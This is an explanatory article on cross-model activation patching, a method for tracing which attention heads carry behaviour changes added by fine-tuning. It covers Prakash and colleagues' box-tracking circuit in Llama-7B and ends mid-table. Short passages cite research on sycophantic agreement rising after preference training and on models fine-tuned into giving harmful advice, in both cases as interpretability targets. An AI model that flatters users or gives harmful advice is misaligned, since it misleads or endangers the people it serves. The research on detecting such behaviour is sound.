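# Attributing behaviour changes from fine-tuning to attention heads by cross-model patching

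## What does it mean to trace a trained behaviour to attention heads?

Cross-model patching is a method for finding which parts of a language model are responsible for a behaviour that further training added or strengthened. A researcher runs the versions of the model from before and after that training on the same text, copies some internal values from one version into the other, and checks whether this transfers the behaviour. Most of this work is on attention heads, the small units that move information from one word of a text to another. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a neural network performs.

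Llama-7B is a language model that Meta released in 2023. If a short text places seven objects in seven lettered boxes and ends with "Box F contains the", the model should continue with the object in box F. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, found that the model got 66% of 500 such tasks right, where guessing among the seven objects would give 14%. Two versions with extra training on arithmetic got 82%. That training included no boxes, so something inside the model that deals with objects and places must have improved as a side effect. Tracing the improvement means finding which parts of the model improved and what they now do that they did not do before.

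### The residual stream and the heads

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each containing a set of attention heads and an MLP, a small network that works on one token at a time. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a token's vector instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running total, the residual stream, as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and later layers use what earlier layers have added. After the last layer, a matrix turns the final token's vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are converted into probabilities for the next token.

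Only attention heads move information between tokens. In the box task, the word "apple" may appear fifty tokens before the end of the prompt, and some head has to move it, or a pointer to it, to the last token, where the model makes its prediction. Studies of such tasks therefore concentrate on heads.

A head has two jobs, settling where to read and settling what to write. For one head at token $t$, in the form that Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, use (it leaves out normalisation and the encoding of word order), the contribution to the residual stream is

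$$a_t = \Big(\sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{t,i}\, v_i\Big) W_O, \qquad \alpha_{t,i} = \operatorname{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $q_t = h_t W_Q$ is the query, $k_i = h_i W_K$ the key and $v_i = h_i W_V$ the value. The vector $h$ is the residual stream as it enters the layer, $d$ is the length of the query, and the four matrices $W$ are the head's learned weights.

The head compares the query at the current token with the key at every token up to that point. The softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern. The head then averages the value vectors using those weights, and the output projection $W_O$ maps the average to the dimension of the residual stream. "Head output" can mean the vector before or after $W_O$, and studies differ on which they use. The choice usually makes little difference within one model,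 but it matters when comparing two models with different $W_O$ matrices.

Elhage and colleagues point out that the two jobs are separate: $W_Q$ and $W_K$ govern which tokens the head reads, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ govern what it takes from them and writes. Training can therefore improve a head on the box task in at least two ways. Suppose (with invented numbers) that at the final token the head puts half its attention weight on "apple" and spreads the rest over the other six objects. Training could raise the weight on "apple" to 0.8, so that the head writes more about "apple" and less about the other objects. Or it could leave the attention pattern alone and change the value vectors so that the head's output distinguishes the objects more clearly. Either change raises the logit for "apple".

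Contributions from different heads simply add up. If a layer has $H$ heads, which contribute $a_t^{(1)}$ to $a_t^{(H)}$ at token $t$, and its MLP adds $m_t$, then the residual stream leaves the layer as

$$h_t^{\text{out}} = h_t + \big(a_t^{(1)} + \dots + a_t^{(H)}\big) + m_t$$

Real implementations join the results of all heads in a layer and multiply once by a large matrix, which gives the same result. The step from the last vector to the logits is also linear if we ignore normalisation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses this to write each logit as a sum with one term per component, so every head has a direct contribution to every prediction. That contribution can leave out much of what a head does. A head in an early layer may add almost nothing directly to the logit for "apple" and still be essential, because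 a later head depends on its output to form the right query.

### What fine-tuning changes

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text (close to six trillion tokens for a recent open model). Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, more specific dataset. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the network.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the common alternative to full fine-tuning, and it trains far fewer parameters. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learn only an addition to it, $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while $B$ and $A$ at rank 8 have 65,536 together. Since $B$ starts at zero, training begins from exactly the original model. After training, one can add $BA$ to $W_0$ to get a single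 matrix of the original shape. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, with rank 4 and only the query and value matrices adapted, the stored file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The two arithmetic-trained versions of Llama-7B, one trained with LoRA and the other with full fine-tuning, both reached 82%.

Both methods leave the architecture unchanged, so every head in the fine-tuned model has a counterpart at the same layer and head index in the original. Without these counterparts, comparing the two models head by head would make little sense.

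Commercial and open chat models go through several rounds of fine-tuning, together called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate written examples of good responses. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt and learns to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own responses, and a reward determines which ones are reinforced. One widely used variant, which *WildTrace* (2026) describes among the standard recipes, samples a group of answers to one question and scores each against the rest. When answers can be checked, as in mathematics or code, the reward can come from a fixed rule instead of a learned judge.

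Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained in these stages, in that order, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the checkpoint from each with *Olmo 3*. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version used about 2.3 million reasoning examples for SFT, 200,000 pairs for DPO and 105,000 prompts for RL. By comparing checkpoints, a researcher can sometimes trace a behaviour to a stage before examining the model's internals. For example, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the rate at which Olmo-3-7B sycophantically agrees with its user more than doubled after DPO and remained elevated through RL.

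In any before-and-after comparison, the "base" model is the checkpoint from which the training under study began, and it can differ greatly from a raw pretrained model. For example, the SFT stage of Olmo's ordinary chat model started from the reasoning model's SFT checkpoint, which had already learned to follow instructions.

### Patching and ablation within one model

Cross-model patching grew out of activation patching, which uses one model and two prompts. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as three runs. In the first, the researcher gives the model the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its activations, the vectors its components produce. In the second, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the second, but the researcher replaces one component's output with the value saved from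 the first run. If this shifts the model's prediction towards "Paris", the component carries information that matters for the answer.

To put a number on this, take the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" in each run and compute

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

where "clean" is the Eiffel Tower run and "corrupted" the Colosseum run. If the difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 0 after the patch, recovery is 0.5. A value of 1 means that the patch restored the behaviour completely. Repeating the procedure for every head gives a map of the ones that matter.

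The map covers only what differs between the two runs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and the same sentence about Joe Biden. This will find components that deal with who the person is, but it will miss any that represent that the answer should be a country, since that is the same in both sentences. Similarly, patching between two models run on the same text will miss whatever the models do alike.

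Ablation is a blunter method, in which the researcher removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average over many texts, and checks which behaviours fail. The average is usually better because it keeps the inputs to the rest of the network closer to their normal values. Ablation tests whether a component is necessary, whereas patching clean values into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient, and a component can be one without the other.

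An ablation can make an important head look dispensable. In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, Sen Sharma and colleagues identified 122 heads that seemed to encode which sub-task the model would write next. When they stopped all the other heads from layer 20 upward (about 93% of the heads there) from attending to the description of that sub-task, the model still mostly wrote the right code, so access through the 122 was enough. But the model also mostly succeeded when they blocked only the 122, presumably because other heads could retrieve the same information. Performance fell sharply only when they blocked a broader set of 250. Heimersheim and Nanda describe similar "backup heads", which do little until a researcher disables the usual head and then partly compensate for its loss.

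A circuit is a small set of components, with the connections between them, that accounts for most of a model's performance on some task. A typical test ablates all the heads outside the proposed circuit and measures how much of the performance remains. No single experiment is enough to confirm a circuit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, calls for a pattern of results in which patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, and the effect holds on examples not used to find the circuit.

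### Why a changed head is weak evidence

Comparing the two models' attention patterns and listing the heads that changed most takes less work than patching, but it isn't enough to identify the heads responsible for a behaviour. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so many heads will look at least slightly different, including heads with no bearing on the behaviour. A head's attention may also shift a lot while no later component uses its output. Attention patterns also leave out the size of the value vectors being averaged, so a large attention weight on a token with a tiny value vector contributes very little to the head's output. Ferrando and colleagues note that researchers generally regard attention weights alone as an unfaithful explanation of what a model does.

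*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal of harmful requests to explain which conclusions different kinds of evidence support. If activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse, refusal is decodable there, but the layer does not necessarily compute it, since an earlier computation could be driving both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes the refusals, then intervening there affects refusal on the prompts tested, but this does not show that one has found *the* refusal mechanism. The same distinction applies to attention heads and fine-tuning. A difference in a head's pattern after training is a correlation. Copying the head's output into the base model is an intervention, and if it reproduces part of the new behaviour, it supports a considerably stronger claim, though only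 for the texts and the measure that the study used.

### Three possible answers, and a separate question

Once the interventions have singled out some heads, a study may find that a head does the same job better after fine-tuning, which is called amplification. For example, a head that already fetched the contents of the right box may now fetch them more reliably. The study may also find that a head does a new job, such as copying the noun that goes with the queried box when it used to copy the most recent noun. Or it may find that a head that played no part in the task before fine-tuning now does.

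Telling these apart takes experiments on the base model as well as the fine-tuned one, to show what the head did before training and whether removing it then made any difference. More than one answer can also be true. Prakash and colleagues favoured amplification as the explanation for the box task, though their arithmetic-trained models also used additional heads. Whether a head counts as strengthened or new also depends partly on the study's threshold. A head responsible for half a percent of the base model's performance counts as new under a one-percent cut-off but as an existing head under one below half a percent.

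All three answers concern which heads carry the change while the model runs, not which weights training altered. A head's query, key and value all depend on $h$, the sum of everything that earlier layers have written. If training altered only an early layer, a head twenty layers later could therefore produce a very different output with its own four matrices unchanged. Patching would correctly identify that head as a carrier of the change. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a component that looks decisive in its activations may only be collecting or amplifying a signal from upstream. Identifying the carrier may be enough for a researcher who wants to block the behaviour at run time, but finding what training altered requires copying weights, instead of activations, from one model to the other.

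## How are head activations moved from one model to another?

Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching (CMAP) in 2024. It copies activations from one model, the donor, into the other, the recipient. For a chosen set of heads, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the donor on a text and store the output of each chosen head at each chosen token.
2. Run the recipient on the same text, unpatched, and record how it behaves.
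3. Run the recipient on the text again. Whenever the computation reaches a chosen head, overwrite that head's output with the stored one.
4. Let the rest of the network continue as usual, on the recipient's own weights.
5. Compare the recipient's behaviour with and without the patch, and average over many texts.

The two models have to read exactly the same tokens, or the stored vectors end up at the wrong positions. Mismatches can occur even between checkpoints from one training pipeline. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, note that the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 has a different chat template (the fixed text that wraps a user's message) after DPO than after RL, with one extra token. If each checkpoint used its own template, the positions would not line up. Patching a model with its own activations is a simple test of the code, since it should change nothing. Haseeb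 and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, ran this check and got the original scores back.

A patched head no longer responds to its input. Suppose the patched set contains one head in layer 10 and another in layer 20. Patching the first changes the second's input, but the second's output is still the one stored from the donor. That stored output reflects everything the donor computed in its first nineteen layers, so finding out whether training changed the head itself requires copying its weights.

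### Notation

Sun and colleagues write the operation in do-notation, a convention from the study of cause and effect. The expression $do(z \leftarrow v)$ means that the researcher forces $z$ to take the value $v$, whatever would otherwise have determined it. If $z_c(x \mid M)$ is the output of head $c$ when model $M$ reads text $x$, then ordinary patching from a clean prompt into a corrupted one is

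$$M\big(x_{\text{corrupted}} \mid do(z_c \leftarrow z_c(x_{\text{clean}} \mid M))\big)$$

and patching a set of heads $C$ from the fine-tuned model into the base model is

$$\widetilde{M}_{\text{base}}^{(C)}(x) = M_{\text{base}}\big(x \mid do(z_c \leftarrow z_c(x \mid M_{\text{ft}}))\ \text{for every } c \in C\big)$$

Only the text changes in the first expression, and only the model changes in the second. Swapping "base" and "ft" gives the reverse patch.

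The recovery ratio carries over from ordinary patching, with the donor in place of the clean run and the unpatched recipient in place of the corrupted one. For a readout $F$, such as accuracy,

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{F(\text{patched recipient}) - F(\text{recipient})}{F(\text{donor}) - F(\text{recipient})}$$

Recovery can also be negative or exceed 1. Sun and colleagues compute the ratio for each text and average the ratios. This becomes unstable when the two models barely differ on some text, because the denominator is close to zero. Haseeb and Tahir therefore rank heads by the raw change and report a ratio only where the gap is at least 0.001. When the metric is accuracy, one has to divide the average change by the average gap, because on many prompts both models are right or both are wrong and the gap is zero.

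In ordinary patching, the researcher chooses what differs between the two runs, for instance by swapping one name for another. In cross-model patching, the runs differ in everything that training changed about how the model processes the text. Sun and colleagues say they do not assume that the fine-tuned model differs only in the capability they study, so the researcher has to choose texts and a readout that isolate the behaviour of interest.

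### The two directions

Patching fine-tuned outputs into the base model tests whether the chosen heads' new outputs are sufficient to produce the behaviour when the rest of the model is as it was before training. Patching base outputs into the fine-tuned model tests whether the trained behaviour depends on those heads. Someone who hopes to switch off a harmful behaviour at run time needs the result of the second test.

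Suppose a base model answers 60% of test questions correctly and its fine-tuned version answers 80%. A researcher patches the activations of some heads from each model into the other and, as a control, patches those of an equal number of randomly chosen heads into the base model.

| Run | Accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, unpatched | 0.60 | |
| Base model with the chosen heads from the fine-tuned model | 0.75 | 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75 |
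| Base model with random heads from the fine-tuned model | 0.61 | 0.01 / 0.20 = 0.05 |
| Fine-tuned model, unpatched | 0.80 | |
| Fine-tuned model with the chosen heads from the base model | 0.70 | 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.50 |

Patching the chosen heads transfers three quarters of the improvement, while patching random heads transfers almost none. In the reverse direction, the gap and the change are both negative, so recovery is still positive. It equals the share of the gain that the fine-tuned model loses. The model loses half of its gain without the new outputs of the chosen heads.

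These ratios can look more precise than they are. If the test has 100 questions, one extra correct answer raises accuracy by 0.01 and recovery by 0.05, so the whole effect of the random heads could come from one question. The imprecision grows as the gap between the models shrinks. Gupta and colleagues measure how much a hint towards a wrong answer raises the probability of that answer. The DPO and RL checkpoints of Tulu-3-8B, an open chat model, differ by only about 0.06 on this measure. One change to the RL checkpoint's attention closed an estimated 0.51 of that gap on 24 test items, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 1.00.

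### Which part of the head to patch

Write $z = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$ for a head's output before the projection and $zW_O$ for its output after it. With superscripts $B$ for the base model and $F$ for the fine-tuned one, the total change in what the head writes splits into two parts:

$$z^F W_O^F - z^B W_O^B = (z^F - z^B)\,W_O^B + z^F\,(W_O^F - W_O^B)$$

Patching $z$ into the base model adds only the first part, because the base model applies its own projection. Patching the projected contribution adds both parts. If training did not change $W_O$, as in the GPT-3 experiment where LoRA adapted only the query and value matrices, the second part is zero and the two patches are equivalent.

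Recent studies differ in whether they patch a head's output before or after the projection $W_O$. Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful advice with LoRA on all attention and MLP projections, and they patch the projected contribution, including the LoRA update to $W_O$. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, also trained LoRA on every linear layer, but they replace $z$ when they patch single heads. Their head scores therefore leave out any changes training made to those heads' output projections. A head that changed mainly in $W_O$ would score low in their experiment but could score high in Haseeb and Tahir's.

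The change in $z$ splits further:

$$z^F - z^B = \sum_i (\alpha_i^F - \alpha_i^B)\,v_i^B + \sum_i \alpha_i^F\,(v_i^F - v_i^B)$$

Patching only the attention pattern into the base model gives the first sum, in which the head weights tokens as the fine-tuned head does but uses the base model's value vectors. In the invented box example, where training raised the weight on "apple" from 0.5 to 0.8, a pattern patch would transfer the whole improvement. If training had instead made the value vectors more distinct, the pattern patch would do nothing. Gupta and colleagues swapped patterns this way between the DPO and RL checkpoints of two open models. They patched all heads in six consecutive middle layers at once and computed everything else with the recipient's own weights.

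One can also patch earlier in the computation, at the queries, keys or values. A query patch changes what the current token's query matches, and a key patch changes the representations of earlier tokens that the query is compared with. Gupta and colleagues swapped each of the three separately to see which part of attention had changed. In a query patch, the recipient compares the donor's queries with its own keys, so the result is meaningful only if the two models still encode queries and keys in compatible ways.

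In many recent models, several heads share one set of keys and values. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 query heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, so changing one set affects four heads. Two studies that patch within a single model avoid this problem. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patches $z$, which is separate for each query head even when the keys and values are shared. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of a vision-language model, patches keys but uses the new keys to compute only one head's attention scores. The other three heads in the group use the original keys.

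Patching attention patterns can also test whether an earlier change affects the answer by changing where later heads attend. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) does this within one model, using prompts with and without a persuasive element. It first patches the output of an early attention layer and records how the patterns of certain later heads change. One test then installs only those changed patterns, without the early patch. The other keeps the early patch but holds the later heads' patterns at their original values. If the first test reproduces the effect and the second blocks it, the early layer acts mainly through the later heads' attention patterns. The same tests would work with a fine-tuned donor and a base recipient.

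### Token positions

A patch at the last token of the prompt can affect the prediction directly or through later components at the same token. A patch at an earlier token can affect it only if later heads move its effect to the last token. The choice of which positions to patch therefore determines which routes the experiment covers.

Haseeb and Tahir patch every token position, as do Zhu and colleagues. This requires no hypothesis about which positions matter for a head, but it doesn't show which position produced a large effect. Prakash and colleagues instead define a circuit as a set of heads at particular tokens. In the box task, their circuit includes some heads only at the last token and others only at the letter of the box in the question. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* restricts its pattern patches to the last token of the prompt. Patching fewer positions gives a more specific result, but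 it misses heads whose effect comes from other positions.

### Patching while the model writes

In the box task, the answer is one token, so a single run per prompt is enough. A behaviour such as giving dangerous advice or reasoning at length appears only over hundreds or thousands of tokens. The simplest approach is to run both models on an existing response. Zhu and colleagues do this for single heads, using the first 2,048 tokens of recorded responses. Heads are easy to compare because the text is the same in every condition, but the experiment cannot show what the patched model would have written.

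When the recipient has to generate text with the patch active, the donor generates none of its own. At each step, the donor processes the prompt and everything the recipient has generated so far, and the researcher copies the donor's activations for those tokens into the recipient. The patched recipient then generates the next token, which both models process in the next step. If the donor generated its own response, the two texts would soon diverge and the donor's activations would be for different words. Haseeb and Tahir generate text this way while replacing five heads.

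Zhu and colleagues use the same scheme for a different kind of activation. Their models belong to the Qwen3 family, which can answer either after long written reasoning or without it. The original model is the released Qwen3 checkpoint, and the fine-tuned model comes from RL in the mode without reasoning. They do not patch heads here. Instead they replace one small component of the residual stream after every layer but the last:

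$$h_{\text{recipient}} \leftarrow h_{\text{recipient}} + QQ^{\top}(h_{\text{donor}} - h_{\text{recipient}})$$

The columns of $Q$ are eight perpendicular unit vectors that separate the two modes in the original model. The formula makes the recipient match the donor along these directions and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

Models normally save the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Zhu and colleagues give each model its own store, so the recipient's saved keys and values contain the effects of earlier patches, while the donor's do not. The procedure needs both models in memory and roughly doubles the computation per token. The donor also has to process text that it might never have generated.

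### Choosing the heads

A model with a few billion parameters can have a thousand heads or more, which is too many to test every combination. The most common approach is to patch each head alone and rank the heads by their effect. Haseeb and Tahir patch, one at a time, all 368 heads in the 23 layers before the point where they measure the effect, and keep the top five. Zhu and colleagues test 864 heads in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

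The effects of patching heads one at a time do not add up to the effect of patching them together. In Zhu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, the individual effects sum to 2.5 times the full difference between the two models. In their smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, they sum to −0.4 times that difference, and one head has an effect of −35%. Part of the reason is double counting. If training changed an early head and a later head passes the change on, patching either head produces much of the same effect. Two heads with large individual effects therefore may not have a larger effect together than either has alone.

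Greedy stacking accounts for this overlap. It starts by patching the best single head, then tries adding each remaining head, keeps the best addition, and repeats until recovery stops rising. Choosing ten heads out of 1,000 takes 9,955 patched runs per text, compared with 1,000 for a simple ranking. Because it adds one head at a time, the method can still miss two heads that have an effect only when patched together.

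*How VLMs Plan What's Next* uses less compute than a greedy search. It ranks all 1,152 heads individually, then patches the top 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 together to see how many are needed. Prakash and colleagues used greedy search in the opposite direction, to remove heads from a circuit that was too large. They started with 90 heads in Llama-7B and dropped those that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's performance, which left 72.

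A researcher who already knows the circuit can patch its heads in groups. Prakash and colleagues first traced the circuits of the two arithmetic-trained models and sorted the heads into four groups by their position in the circuit. They then trained a mask, a list with a zero or one for each head, to pick out the heads in each group that carried a particular kind of information. Because gradient descent adjusts the whole mask at once, it can find heads that work only in combination. Cross-model patching then required only four comparisons per model, and each result could be linked to a known step in the computation. This approach cannot detect contributions from heads outside the circuit.

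Attribution patching is the fastest way to rank heads. It estimates the effect of a patch from the slope of the readout, without carrying out the patch:

$$F(\text{patched recipient}) - F(\text{recipient}) \approx (z_c^{\text{donor}} - z_c^{\text{recipient}}) \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_c}$$

The gradient, taken in the recipient, measures how the readout would respond to a tiny change in each entry of the head's output. Multiplying it by the difference between the two models' outputs for that head gives a score. According to *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), the method takes two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas exact patching takes a new forward pass for every head. In the cross-model version, the donor runs one forward pass, and the recipient runs the other forward pass and the backward pass.

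The estimate treats the readout as a linear function of the head's output, so it is reliable only when the change is small. If a head's new output would shift a later head's attention from one token to another, the slope at the starting point may barely reflect that shift. Sun and colleagues therefore use the approximation to shortlist components, then apply the exact intervention to the highest-ranked ones.

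Among hundreds of heads, some will score highly by chance whatever the ranking method, so the final test needs new texts. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* uses one set of examples to rank heads, another to decide how many to keep, and a third for a single final run. Zhu and colleagues rank heads on 30 responses and measure the best ones again on 60 others. The largest effects in the three model sizes barely changed, from 44%, 37% and 54% on the first set to 44%, 37% and 56% on the second.

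### Choosing the readout

Prakash and colleagues use accuracy, which is easy to interpret but discards a lot of information. A head that moves the correct answer from fifth place to second doesn't change accuracy, since the model's answer is still wrong. The logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one registers every such shift. Zhang and Nanda recommend it for this reason, and also because it detects heads that push the model away from the right answer. The probability of the right answer can miss these heads, since a probability already near zero can barely fall.

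Some behaviours have no single right token. One option is to compare the whole next-token distribution with the fine-tuned model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. Sun and colleagues use it for the components that turn an instruction into output. The divergence is affected by any change in the predictions, including changes in style unrelated to the behaviour. Haseeb and Tahir use a more targeted measure. For each prompt, they take one fixed harmful answer and one fixed harmless answer and compare the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to each.

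Another option is to measure inside the network. The researcher finds a direction $u$ in the residual stream that goes with the behaviour and checks how far a patch moves the model along it. Zhu and colleagues take $u$ to be the average difference between the original model's activations with and without its reasoning mode, on the same text. The shift is then

$$s = \frac{(\bar h_{\text{patched}} - \bar h_{\text{original}}) \cdot u}{\lVert u \rVert^2}$$

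where $\bar h$ is the average residual stream over the response. A value of 1 means that the patch has moved the model as far along $u$ as switching on the reasoning mode would. This is cheap enough to compute for hundreds of heads, since nobody has to generate or grade any text. Its weakness is that the direction may stand for more than the behaviour. Haseeb and Tahir build theirs from harmful answers minus harmless ones, and they warn that it may also encode differences in content or style.

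The most direct way to measure the behaviour is to judge what the patched model writes. Haseeb and Tahir use another language model to score every response for alignment and coherence, and they count a response as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 70 for coherence. Without the coherence requirement, a patch that turned the output into nonsense would look like a change in values. Judged text is slow to produce and varies from sample to sample, so they rank heads by the internal direction and generate text only for the final test. Using both measures seems sensible, because a high score on the direction alone wouldn't show whether the heads affect anything a user would notice.

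### Why the two directions can disagree

In the worked example, the heads transferred 75% of the gain, but the fine-tuned model lost only 50% of it without them. This difference does not necessarily indicate an error.

Suppose training improved two heads, A and B. If either improvement is enough to produce the new behaviour, patching A into the base model transfers the whole gain, while reverting A in the fine-tuned model loses none of it because B still produces the behaviour. If the behaviour requires both improvements, patching A into the base model transfers none of the gain, while reverting A in the fine-tuned model removes all of it. The two directions are guaranteed to agree only when the heads' contributions add up. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) found a case of the first kind within a single model. The attention in its second layer could produce the right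 answer on a copying task, but this was redundant because the first layer had already written the answer into the residual stream.

The unpatched parts of the model also differ between the two directions. When the base model receives head outputs from the fine-tuned model, its later layers must use them without having been fine-tuned themselves. If fine-tuning also improved how the later layers use those outputs, the patch into the base model will recover less of the behaviour change than the reverse patch removes.

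Even when contributions do add up, the two patching directions can disagree when measured by accuracy. Suppose the right answer to a question trails by 1 logit in the base model and leads by 3 in the fine-tuned one, and the chosen heads account for 2 logits of that 4-logit change. Patching them into the base model moves the logit difference from −1 to +1, so the answer becomes correct. Reverting them in the fine-tuned model moves it from +3 to +1, so the answer stays correct. Measured by accuracy, the heads transfer the whole gain yet none of it depends on them, while recovery measured by logit difference is 0.5 in both directions. When the two accuracy results diverge, repeating the experiment with the logit difference is a good first step.

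Zhu and colleagues' experiment with the eight directions gave the opposite result to the worked example. RL had raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition mathematics from 0.189 to 0.411. Restoring the original model's values along those directions removed 75% of the gain, while giving the original model the trained values transferred only 50%. This would be expected if the change along these directions depends on other changes that RL made. But the test used only 90 problems with two responses each, so the difference between 75% and 50% is ten responses out of 180. The results are enough to show that the eight directions matter, since eight directions chosen for their high variance removed only 22% of the gain and transferred 25%. The sample is too small to establish that the removed and transferred shares really differ.

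## Why did arithmetic training make a model better at tracking objects?

Cross-model patching began as a way to explain what changed inside Llama-7B when training on arithmetic unexpectedly made it better at recalling which object is in which box. Prakash and colleagues first worked out how the base model does the task, then checked whether the fine-tuned models do it the same way, and only then patched activations from one model into another.

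### The task and the four models

A typical prompt in the box task reads "The apple is in Box F, the key is in Box Q, the lamp is in Box D", then four more such clauses, and finally "Box Q contains the". No object moves, so the model only has to recall what Box Q contains. The task adapts an older test in which the description reads "Box Q contains the key", so a model can answer by finding earlier text identical to the question and copying the next word. Prakash and colleagues put the object before the box to block that shortcut.

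They compared Llama-7B with three models fine-tuned from it. Vicuna-7B, trained on conversations that users had shared online, scored 0.67 on 500 tasks against Llama-7B's 0.66, a difference of about five answers. In *Goat*, Liu and Low (2023) created Goat-7B by using LoRA to train Llama-7B on about a million arithmetic questions and answers generated by a short program. FLoat-7B was trained on the same data with full fine-tuning. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B both scored 0.82.

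Arithmetic training may have helped because it gave the model practice at fetching the right item from earlier in the text, a skill the box task also needs. Liu and Low taught their model to multiply large numbers in written steps. To multiply 397 by 4,429, for example, it rewrites the problem as 4,429 × (300 + 90 + 7) and then expands the bracket, which means copying 4,429 three times. But nobody tested whether this practice caused the gain. The experiments of Prakash and colleagues show where in the model the improvement appears, but not which feature of the training data produced it.

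### Finding the circuit

The researchers used path patching to find the heads that matter. Ordinary activation patching replaces a head's output for every later component. Path patching replaces it for only one chosen receiver, so it can show that one head matters because of what it sends to another.

They took 300 prompts and paired each with a noise prompt that had a different question, different labels and different objects. For each candidate path, they inserted the activation from the noise prompt and computed

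$$\text{score} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{original}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct object. A score of −0.2 means that the correct answer lost a fifth of its probability. The search ran backwards from the output. It began with the heads that most affect the final logits directly (Group A), then looked for the heads that most affect Group A (Group B), and in the same way found Groups C and D.

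Pruning from 90 heads to 72 reduced Group A from 50 heads to 40, Group B from 10 to 7 and Group C from 25 to 20, while Group D stayed at 5. In a large group, removing one head often changes little because the others do the same job. The researchers therefore tested each head after removing up to 30% of the others in its group.

Some heads appear more than once because they work at several places in the prompt. Head 23 in layer 11, for example, is in three groups. The 72 entries correspond to 67 different heads, out of 1,024 in the model.

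When the researchers replaced the output of each head outside this set with that head's average, the 72 remaining heads scored 0.66, the same as the whole model. Random sets with the same number of heads at each token scored almost zero. All the MLPs were left intact, so the experiment tests which heads are needed but doesn't measure how much the MLPs contribute.

A matching score does not prove that the model uses only these heads. Removing the seven Group B heads lowered accuracy to 0.02 in the circuit, but to 0.23 in the full model. Other heads evidently contribute, or compensate when the usual ones are missing, and Prakash and colleagues accept that their circuit is incomplete.

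### One prompt through the four groups

Take the prompt above, which ends in "Box Q contains the". The answer is "key", the second of the seven objects.

1. At the "Q" in "the key is in Box Q", the five Structure Reader heads (Group D) attend to the words of that clause and gather information about it.
2. At the "Q" in the question, the Position Detector heads (Group C) attend to the earlier "Q" and copy what the Structure Readers wrote there. They pass on the object's position, roughly "second in the list".
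3. At the final "the", the Position Transmitter heads (Group B) attend to the "Q" in the question and bring the position to the last token.
4. Also at the final "the", the Value Fetcher heads (Group A) build their queries from that position. This leads them to attend to "key", and they copy the object's identity into the residual stream, which raises the logit for "key".

Llama-7B passes along a kind of address and fetches the object only at the last step. A model could also have solved the task by copying "key" to the box label early on and from there to the end of the prompt.

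A separate test supports this picture. The researchers stopped the last token from attending to a chosen earlier token in every layer, then restored access one layer at a time. The last token needed access to the box label in the question during the earlier layers and to the object itself during the later ones. Blocking access to a randomly chosen token did no harm.

### What the heads carry

Attention patterns and path patching show which tokens a head attends to and whether it affects the model's answer, but not what information it passes on. To identify that information, Prakash and colleagues used desiderata-based component masking, a technique from *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (2023). A desideratum is a set of examples, each with an original prompt, an alternate prompt and a target answer. The target is the answer the model should give if the heads carrying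 a certain kind of information have their outputs replaced with those from the alternate prompt.

Suppose the original prompt puts a hat in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a bell in Box Z, and asks about Box X. The alternate prompt puts a cup in Box A, a book in Box B and a coin in Box C. The question in the alternate prompt can then be chosen so that each hypothesis predicts a different answer:

| What the patched heads carry | Alternate prompt asks about | Target answer |
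|---|---|---|
| The object's identity | Box B | book |
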